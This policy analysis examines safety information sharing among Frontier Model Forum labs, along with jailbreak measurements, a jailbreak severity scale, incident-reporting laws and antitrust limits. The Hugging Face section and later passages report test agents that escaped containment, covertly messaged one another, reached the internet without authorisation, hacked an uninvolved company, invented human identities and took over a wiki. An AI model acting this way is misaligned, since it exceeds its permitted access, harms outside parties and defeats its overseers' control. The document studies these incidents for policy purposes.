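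Methods for making models more capable fall outside the agreement. At the June 2026 hearing, Meserole declined to answer a question about model development because the FMF focuses on safety and security. Some techniques, such as cheap query screening, belong to both areas, and labs have a commercial reason to keep them to themselves.

Outside tests give some idea of how similar the members' defences have become. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then. xAI was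 not a party, but its model did no worse than Google's by this rough measure.

The gap had not closed by November. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get a model to help with chemical weapons. The figure was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a fourfold difference between models from two FMF members.

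These figures suggest that the members have not pooled their best defences, but they do not prove that the exchange failed, since the gap might have been wider without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also belonged to an earlier generation than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the July comparison is a little unfair to Google. And a company can learn about a defence through sharing but choose not to adopt it, because filters cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate customers. FAR.AI based its minimum standard for safeguards on defences that developers were already using in their products, so the weaker models did not fail because the necessary defences had yet to be invented.

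### Do rivals share selectively?

A sceptic could use these observations to argue against safety groups made up only of competitors. Members gain by sharing facts about outside attackers, who threaten them all, but lose by sharing their own failures or methods that give them a commercial edge. Because every member is in the same position, none has needs that would correct this bias. If this holds, the shared information will cover attackers in detail and the labs' own mistakes very little, even if every report is honest.

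Suppose, as an invented example, that in one year the six members experience 60 attacks by outsiders and 40 internal failures, such as a model escaping from a test. If they share 90 per cent of the attacks and 20 per cent of the failures, the shared reports cover 54 attacks and 8 failures. Failures then make up 13 per cent of the reports but 40 per cent of the events. A safety team that planned its work from those reports would worry too much about hackers and too little about its own test environments.

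The claim that labs gain by sharing facts about attackers is well supported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish such facts even without an agreement that requires it. Attackers also use the same tools against many targets. Joyce told the House subcommittee that in January 2026 Google took down a network that more than 500 hostile groups or individuals had been using. A disaster involving any company's model would also probably cause political trouble for all of them, although a lab with strong defences might still prefer its rivals to remain easier targets.

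However, sharing information about attacks also reveals failures, because a successful jailbreak shows that the lab's own safeguards failed. If members have exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks, as the FMF reports, they have admitted to some failures. The admission is easier to make when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, or when the lab has already fixed the flaw. Outsiders cannot tell whether the repositories contain fresh and embarrassing cases or mostly old ones.

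The events of summer 2026 seem to be evidence against the idea that labs lose by revealing their own failures. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other AI companies disclosed their own incidents, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). By 19 August, every major lab had reported some kind of cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had also published each other's weaknesses in 2025.

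But these disclosures were less damaging to the labs, or harder to avoid, than most. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, which could have disclosed the attack itself, and some incidents may have fallen under reporting laws. Once one lab had taken the worst of the publicity, the next had less to fear. A lab would show more willingness to share if it volunteered a failure that had hurt nobody and that no outsider would have found. Reports like that may exist in the FMF's private channel, where they would do the most good, but there is no public evidence either way.

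The message-board episode points to a different obstacle. A lab cannot share a failure it has not understood, even if it wants to, and OpenAI's staff saw one sign of trouble in May but did not recognise how serious it was. The sceptic overlooks that an exchange might help here, because the team at OpenAI might have taken its own sighting more seriously if another company had already described something similar.

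The claim about commercially useful methods is harder to test, because there is no public record of the methods labs keep secret. Members' safeguards differ, which could mean that labs keep their best defences to themselves, but differences in spending and priorities would have the same effect.

No one on the FMF's board of company representatives speaks for users, smaller developers or the public. Even so, each member would like the others to be candid about their failures. Amazon and Microsoft also have reason, as buyers, to ask about faults, because they sell other members' models to their cloud customers. But sharing within the group is voluntary, so members cannot compel it, and a buyer can get its answers through a private contract instead.

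Outsiders would ask for different things. A company in Hugging Face's position would want to know how labs isolate the models they test. A small developer would want defences it could afford to run, and a government tester would want to hear about near-misses. Some of this demand reaches the labs by other routes, because many labs have voluntary arrangements to share information directly with the US government, as Meserole noted in his written testimony. An agency that hears from each lab separately can compare their failures, but it cannot easily tell the other labs what it learns if each company spoke in confidence.

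The FMF's answer to sceptics is that narrow scope and confidentiality make candour possible. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. An engineer who knows that a report will stay among a few colleagues at other labs, and that those labs may use it only for safety, can describe what went wrong in far more detail than a company would publish. On this view, members of a more open body would share fewer secrets, because they would disclose only what their lawyers considered safe for anyone to read.

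The argument is sound as far as confidentiality goes. In the invented example, if secrecy raised the proportion of failures that members share from 20 to 50 per cent, the group would hear about 20 failures alongside the 54 attacks. Failures would then make up 27 per cent of the reports, which is still short of 40 per cent, but members would learn of 12 more failures than before.

The case for a narrow scope is weaker than the case for confidentiality. Confidentiality makes people more willing to speak on any subject because it limits who hears a report, whereas the FMF's narrow categories leave out some of the subjects on which candour is hardest. The FMF could keep its secrecy and still add a category for failures in a lab's own testing, monitoring and security. Some of the caution about scope comes from antitrust law, which Meserole told Congress had made members conservative. But antitrust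 worries better explain silence about training methods or business plans than silence about a badly sealed test environment, which has little to do with prices or market share.

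## What reaches people outside the membership

Outsiders learn the general methods of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) but seldom the specific warnings its members exchange. By the end of July 2026, the FMF had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. None of the titles refers to a specific flaw or accident. Outsiders hear of those only if a member publishes them, a government passes them on, or the FMF opens its private channel to more companies.

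### Published methods

General methods spread well outside the membership. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies: the FMF's six members and Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. METR (2025) also released a template for these policies into the public domain, so a start-up can begin from much the same document as a large lab.

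General advice is a poor substitute for an account of how a particular defence failed. On 3 June 2026 the FMF published a brief on the security of AI agents. The next day Meserole (2026) summarised the brief's reasoning for Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*: models fail in ways that are hard to predict, so firm limits on an agent's environment and tools must contain the damage. OpenAI had such limits around the models it was testing that summer, but the models got past them, and other developers needed to know how.

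### The jailbreak severity scale

The jailbreak severity scale that the FMF released in November 2026 is the publication closest to what members share privately. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the scale grades a jailbreak on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

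An earlier draft from Anthropic shows in detail how such scoring works. Anthropic published it in July 2026, after developing it with the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to models with strong hacking abilities. The background was a dispute with the US government, which had shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to describe the severity of jailbreaks in consistent terms. The FMF's version may use different points and cut-offs.

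Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 means expert-level output with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
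- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets 0.

The sum gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain scores 0, the process ends at level 0. Assessors may raise the final level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

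Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else had would have been serious, but it would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Ratings therefore need dates and should fall as freely available models improve.

Under the fourth axis, publishing a jailbreak raises its severity rating. That makes sense for a measure of present danger, since more attackers can use a public technique. But it also gives a company that wants a low rating a reason not to disclose the flaw. A small developer can use the scale to rank flaws in its own models, but it cannot learn from the scale which jailbreaks the FMF's members have found. The members could help by publishing how many jailbreaks they have recorded at each level.

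### The pilot with non-members

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that it intended to pilot voluntary information sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it still described this as work in progress. Its information-sharing page carried no news of a pilot in late June, and neither did its list of publications in early September. No public record shows that the pilot has begun, though the FMF could have started it privately.

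Who is admitted first matters as much as when. A pilot that starts with frontier companies could include xAI, but not universities or companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models. The FMF also plans to give tools that are too sensitive to publish to a wider group, between members and the public, but it has not explained who could join that group.

### Voluntary channels to government

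Frontier developers can voluntarily share information with the US government whether or not they belong to the FMF. One channel goes to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. Meserole asked Congress to clarify when an agency might have to make public the information a company had volunteered. He also urged Congress to build on existing channels, including other industries' information-sharing centres, before creating new ones.

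US freedom of information law already exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure, but companies want more certainty that the exemption will protect them. The same confidentiality limits what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can tell other labs. CAISI could still include what it learns in general guidance without naming the source, but a small lab would then get the same kind of advice that the Frontier Model Forum already publishes.

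### What the law requires of every developer

Three laws require developers to report serious incidents whether or not they belong to a consortium.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom and how fast | What other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Serious incidents, such as deaths, grave damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | Nothing by right, and authorities must respect confidentiality |
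| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | That office's annual reports |

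Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code is voluntary, but the Act requires companies to report. FMF membership does not determine who signs the code. In 2025 Meta, a member, refused to sign, while xAI, which is not a member, signed the chapter on safety and security.

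None of the three laws gives other developers the details of an incident. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers need such information to revise their safety levels and emergency plans. A yearly summary would arrive too late for that. It would also have to be vague, because there are so few companies that a detailed description would identify the one involved.

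A law can require a company to report incidents to an agency and separately require the agency to circulate the lessons, but the AI laws so far concentrate on the first step. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considered information sharing, near-miss reporting and the choice between mandatory and voluntary channels. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies are planning such a body. It could add reporting rules of its own.

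### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested these routes. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. The main sources are the companies' own accounts: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's July statement (2026), and OpenAI's fuller August account.

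| Date (2026) | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team at OpenAI | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access |
| 5 to 8 July | OpenAI's security team | Agents had caused an outage in an internal software service; the team rebuilt it and told the supplier about a flaw |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems |
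| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face had suffered the attack and told law enforcement |
| 19 to 20 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI made contact |
| 21 July | The public, including other labs | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack |
| 26 August | The public | The full technical findings |

Eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public announcement. For much of that time, the problem was communication within OpenAI. The managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May.

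OpenAI, an FMF member, learned of its own role partly from a company outside the FMF. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and found they already had been. Hugging Face had also announced the attack publicly before it knew who was behind it. Four people told Reuters that the companies first spoke on 20 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The intrusion had ended a week earlier.

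Hugging Face also lacked tools that a better-connected company might have had. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users only after the attack.

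Other developers then had to wait for details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI had promised a report without giving a date. Hugging Face published a 23-page account, with contributions from OpenAI, before the end of the month. OpenAI also notified the supplier of the faulty software and the owners of other services where its models had used exposed credentials. It made sense to tell them first because they could fix the problems.

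The reporting laws probably would not have brought the news out sooner. Nobody died or was injured, so the most obvious ground for reporting under SB 53 does not apply. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the AI Act mostly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI's July statement does not mention a report to a regulator, though the company may have made one. The May sighting harmed nobody and probably would not have been reportable under any of these laws.

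Several similar cases came to light afterwards. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, wrote that Meta's frontier model and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, wrote that agents under test at the UK government's AI Security Institute had invented human identities. Moody also reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki, and that OpenAI had apparently known this for months before it became public. The organisations involved included FMF members, a foreign lab and a government tester. If any of the later tests began after May, a short warning from OpenAI might have helped to prevent an escape.

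### Information hazards and the cost of silence

The FMF's main justification for closed channels is that some safety information is an information hazard, meaning that it is true but people could misuse it. This argument is strong for a working jailbreak, because anyone who obtains one can use it at once, while the developer may need a long time to fix the weakness. Some jailbreaks also work on several companies' models, so one leak could expose them all.

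Anthropic points out that the software security community has long considered responsible public disclosure of vulnerabilities a net benefit, because it helps defenders more than attackers. But that practice relies on the supplier issuing a patch that every user can install. Jailbreaks often have no such patch, especially for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A rough calculation shows when sharing a warning with an outside developer might be worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warning cuts the developer's chance of a serious accident from 5 to 2 per cent, and that an accident does 100 units of harm. The warning then prevents 3 units of expected harm. If the developer has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, sharing is worthwhile as long as a leak would do less than 150 units of harm. A jailbreak that could do 500 units of harm should stay secret, since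 sharing it adds 10 units of expected harm. An account of how a test environment failed might do 20 units of harm if it leaked, so sharing it adds only 0.4.

Secrecy is also less useful when attackers can find the withheld information themselves. AI Frontiers reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Withholding such a jailbreak delays attackers only a little, and it keeps outside developers from testing their own models against it.

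The most useful warning OpenAI could have given in May 2026 was that agents under test had found a way to leave messages for one another and reach the internet from environments meant to prevent both. It could have withheld the software's name and the method until the supplier had fixed the flaw. Developers would have known to check for unexpected traffic, while attackers would have learned almost nothing. The obstacles were OpenAI's failure to understand what it had seen and perhaps embarrassment, not an information hazard.

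Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that conclusion, just as the labs have an interest in discretion. His argument is strongest for containment failures, because they put companies at risk that have nothing to do with the test. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

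Chinese labs are the hardest case for a closed channel. The FMF's members suspect some of them of copying their models and would not want to send them jailbreaks. But if Kimi K3 did escape its test environment, it could next target any system, including one at an FMF member. Members would therefore protect themselves by warning even a lab they distrust about containment.

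## Antitrust limits on what competitors may tell each other

Antitrust law limits what the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) may tell each other, because they compete for the same customers. The limits depend mostly on a message's content. A warning about an attack is almost always lawful, but a promise to hold back a product can expose a company to heavy damages, even if the company's motive is safety.

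### How US courts judge agreements and exchanges

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, has prohibited every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" since 1890. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The plaintiff must also prove an agreement, so a lab that decides alone to delay a model does not break section 1, even if a rival independently does the same.

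Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also had benefits for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits, and if that fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefits. Defendants usually win under the rule of reason and lose under the per se rule, so much of the argument in court is about which rule applies.

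Safety does not excuse every restraint on competition. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points to a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act rests on Congress's judgement that competition produces better results. A company can still argue that an agreement makes its product safer and therefore more attractive to customers, but it can't argue that competition itself is dangerous. People who want AI labs to slow down together come close to making that second argument.

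Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case recover three times their losses, and each defendant is liable for the whole sum. In a hypothetical case where an unlawful agreement cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their losses would be $600 million and the damages would be $1.8 billion.

Exchanging information is not illegal per se, but it can help to prove a secret agreement on prices, and it can violate section 1 even without one. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes, which supplied about 90 per cent of the south-eastern US market, told one another on request the last price they had charged a particular customer. They never agreed to charge the same prices. The Supreme Court still found a violation, because there were few sellers, the boxes were all alike and buyers chose on price. In such a market, a seller who knows a rival's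 latest price has no reason to undercut it by much.

In 1978, in *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court considered plasterboard manufacturers that had phoned one another to check customers' claims of discounts from rivals. The Court said that such exchanges can sometimes make a market more competitive, so judges must consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It regarded exchanges of current prices as the most dangerous to competition.

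In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court turned these remarks into a list of questions. Fourteen oil companies, which employed most of the industry's managers and technical specialists, had pooled salary data through a consultant. The court asked how concentrated the market was and whether the data were current, specific to particular firms and available to the public. Because the data were recent and detailed and employees could not see them, the court let an employee's lawsuit go ahead even though the companies had used a consultant. It did not decide whether they had broken the law.

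By these tests, the form of the FMF's exchange is worrying, because its six members include most of the leading labs and they exchange recent, specific and secret information. The content is mostly harmless, however, because the cases were about prices and wages, and a jailbreak contains no information about either. A court might also define the market broadly enough to include Chinese and open-weight models, which would make the members' share look smaller.

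The antitrust preference for public data gives labs a modest legal reason to publish safety information, since competitors can hardly use a warning that everyone can read to coordinate in private. Admitting more members to a consortium would not have the same effect. A larger group is less likely to leave a rival at a disadvantage, but it also covers more of the market, which increases the antitrust risk of any exchange of commercial plans.

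In EU law, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers similar ground but is stricter on companies that merely listen. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a violation. It also presumed that a company that receives a rival's plans and stays in the market takes them into account. A lab that heard a competitor's launch date at a safety meeting would do well to object and record the objection. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Companies can defend an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains.

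### The carmakers' pact on pollution controls

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a joint safety project to develop equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers had cooperated on this equipment since the 1950s and had licensed the relevant patents to one another without charge. Their stated aim was to get cleaner cars on the road sooner.

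The government also alleged that the carmakers had agreed that none of them would install new equipment before the others. It said they decided in 1961 to delay a device that feeds leaking gases back into the engine until the 1963 models for cars sold outside California. The device was ready for the 1962 models, and at least some of the companies were willing to install it. The government further alleged that the carmakers had agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. After California approved devices made by independent suppliers, the carmakers managed to fit their own to the 1966 models.

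The companies denied the charges and settled later in 1969, so no court ruled on whether the government's account was true. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and required them to license their patents, but it included no admission of guilt.

If the account is right, the free licences and the promise about timing did different kinds of damage. The licences gave each company less reason to invent, because its rivals would get the invention free. But they also spread good ideas, and a carmaker could still win customers by using a device first. The promise about timing removed that reward. It also meant that a regulator could not point to one carmaker's cleaner engine as proof that the others could do better.

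In a similar European case, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a common design for the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic allowed shared technical work but acted against agreements about how well or how soon to use the results.

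In California, suppliers outside the pact exposed the delay. A similar delay by a consortium of AI labs could go unnoticed if no outsider can build comparable safeguards.

### Four messages between labs

The same distinction helps to sort messages between AI labs. The four messages in this table are invented, and the last column is a rough judgement because no court has ruled on anything like them.

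| Message | What a rival could gain from it | Likely legal treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This prompt gets models to explain how to make a nerve agent, and this filter stops it." | A cheaper route to a safe product | Rule of reason, with clear benefits | Low |
| "Our unreleased model completes 70 per cent of our cyberattack tests." | An early idea of how strong the new model is | Rule of reason; the outcome depends on who sees the scores | Moderate |
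| "We will release it on 3 March." | A chance to time its own launch, or to relax until then | Rule of reason for the exchange alone, but useful evidence of a secret agreement | High |
| "None of us will release a model like this first." | Freedom from competition on timing | A limit on output, possibly illegal per se | Very high |

The jailbreak is recent, specific and secret, but the rival learns nothing about prices or output from it. The lab that sends it should leave out the filter's cost per query, because competitors can use costs to predict prices. It should also not ask for a promise that nobody will use a stronger filter, which would repeat the carmakers' alleged mistake.

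Test scores are harder to judge, because the same score can indicate both danger and commercial strength. A model that is very good at hacking is probably very good at programming. The labs could send the scores to a neutral party, such as the government's testing centre, which would tell the others only whether a model had passed an agreed danger level. They could also limit the scores to safety staff who play no part in product decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of the problem in 2025 by testing models that were already on sale, but other labs might need the warning before a model is released.

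Telling competitors a release date rarely makes anyone safer. If a lab is about to launch a model that can find flaws in common software, the people who need notice are the software's makers, and the lab can tell them directly. If it also wants rivals to know, it can announce the date publicly.

When labs are racing, a promise not to release first is the most important message they can exchange for safety, and also the most likely to be unlawful. Felstead notes that the Supreme Court ordinarily condemns agreements between competitors to limit output. A plaintiff would argue that the labs had agreed to withhold a better product from customers who would have bought it.

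### Existing protections

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Such information is usually technical, for example the signature of a piece of malicious software, and reveals little about prices or business plans. The statement describes how the two agencies intend to act and does not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

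The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts private companies from the antitrust laws when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. The exemption fits information about attempted model theft well and information about jailbreaks fairly well, but it does not obviously fit a lab's discovery that its own model can help make biological weapons, since nobody has attacked a computer system.

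The Act has also become unreliable. It lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months, then extended it to 30 September 2026. A company relying on the exemption now has to check whether Congress has renewed it again, and cannot assume it will last as long as a consortium does.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, protects joint research and now also covers joint production and some work on standards. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if the members notify the agencies in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. In the subscriber example, damages would fall from $1.8 billion to $600 million. The Act suits a shared project to build better safety tests. It protects neither unnecessary exchanges about prices, sales or marketing nor agreements to restrict the marketing of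 products that come from outside the venture. The agencies also publish the members' names and the venture's aims.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained with examples how officials would assess joint projects. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines as outdated without replacing them. The FTC approved the withdrawal 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented because he objected to leaving businesses without guidance just before a change of administration.

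Withdrawing the guidelines probably reduced labs' confidence more than their legal protection. The guidelines' safe harbour covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, and the FMF's members almost certainly hold more. In 2023 the agencies had already withdrawn a similar rule for health care, which lawyers in other industries used as a rough guide. It covered surveys of prices and wages run by a third party, with data more than three months old from at least five contributors. A three-month delay makes sense for wage data, but a warning about a jailbreak may be useless by then.

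In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaborations between competitors. Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI labs. In new guidelines, the agencies could state that technical warnings are normally lawful and explain when the rule of reason would apply to an agreed pause. Meanwhile, a consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would currently challenge a proposed project. The letter offers some reassurance about federal enforcement, but like the 2014 statement, it does not prevent private lawsuits.

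### Does legal doubt keep labs from sharing?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even cooperation that is clearly beneficial. An article in Lawfare adds that the mere perception that officials might act can put off cautious companies. The argument holds only if the law is unclear, this lack of clarity is what holds labs back, the information they withhold matters for safety, and clearer law would persuade them to release it.

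The FMF's exchange about adversarial distillation is a test of these antitrust limits. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share signs that outsiders were training models on their outputs. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, cites public reports that Chinese actors had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from leading US models.

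The law is unclear on parts of this exchange. Telling another lab what a distillation attack looks like in server logs is close to the sharing that the agencies approved in 2014. Naming the customers behind the attack is closer to exchanging customer lists. If the labs then agreed to cut those customers off, a plaintiff could call it a boycott, since some of them sell cheaper models that compete with the labs' own. The 2015 Act may not protect the labs, because it excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Large networks of fake accounts probably go beyond that, though a lawyer could reasonably doubt it.

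It is less certain whether this doubt held the labs back. They began the exchange without an exemption, three months before senators introduced a bill to create one. Still, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in April that uncertainty about antitrust guidance was limiting what the companies shared, and Meserole told Congress much the same in June. Both accounts come from people close to companies that would benefit from looser rules, and commercial secrecy would also limit sharing. The FMF spent a year preparing its March 2025 agreement, partly on legal protections. That is better evidence that the law hinders sharing, although it only delayed it.

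The withheld information would also have to matter for safety. Distillation mainly threatens the labs' income and the US lead over China. It becomes a safety problem if the copied model keeps dangerous abilities but loses the safeguards, which is plausible. Containment failures matter more directly, but an antitrust exemption would not have led OpenAI to warn other labs about the unauthorised message board in May 2026, because its staff had not understood what they were seeing.

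Suppose a lab withholds 40 reports in a year, 10 because its lawyers object and 30 because its managers do. An antitrust exemption could release at most 10, but it would also make the managers' reasons visible. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI made this argument for the Senate bill, saying that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". Legal doubt remains a believable reason for caution about naming customers and acting against them together.

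### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 23 July 2026, with a companion bill in the House. The Senate sent the Senate bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026).

The bill would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about a "covered" AI security risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with it. The purpose can still count as exclusive if an insubstantial part of the activity serves other ends. The second would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce such risks, if they first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing.

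The bill covers risks including the theft or distillation of a model by a hostile state such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that evades its developer's control or dangerously improves itself. OpenAI's escaping models would probably have qualified, because the bill covers AI that makes itself much harder to contain. The bill is broader than the FMF's agreement, which does not clearly cover a lab's accidents.

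A company that uses the exemption would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. A recipient would lose the protection if it used the information for something else or lacked reasonable internal controls. The threat of losing protection would strengthen the FMF's rules on permitted uses, which have no known penalty. The exemption would be open to any two companies, so a member could warn a small developer as safely as it warns another member, but no company would be required to share.

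*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, says the protection covers work done through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Google is the only FMF member listed there as an endorser. Other supporters include Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. In the statement that Banks's office released, Slater acknowledges that sharing between rivals can harm competition but says the exemption is well designed to keep that risk small.

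An earlier version appeared in the Congressional Record (2026) on 13 July, as an amendment that the two senators proposed to the annual defence bill. The changes over the next ten days mostly widened the protection for delays:

| Point | Amendment, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Exchange information to coordinate strategies for them | Coordinate and enter into agreements |
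| Whom they must notify | The Attorney General | The head of the antitrust division |
| When the government can remove the protection | If the Attorney General determines that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably harming competition | If the companies cannot prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that their actions will probably increase AI security risks overall |

Under the bill, the Attorney General could no longer end an agreement merely by determining that it unreasonably harmed competition. If the companies proved their purpose, the government would have to show that the agreement made AI more dangerous.

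The bill's safeguards are weaker for agreements to delay than for information sharing. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but in the text that prohibition applies only to the exchange of information. A court might well find that companies that divided up a market did not act exclusively for safety, but the bill leaves that for the court to decide. Companies must give notice of a delay but need not wait for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. It also keeps the notices secret, so smaller developers and customers might never learn that an agreement existed.

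The part on information also has a gap. Unlike the 2015 Act, it does not rule out exchanges about future competitive planning. A lab could argue that it told a rival its launch date for security reasons. The lab would have to prove this, but the 2015 Act's wording would have settled the matter more simply.

### The request for a coordinated slowdown

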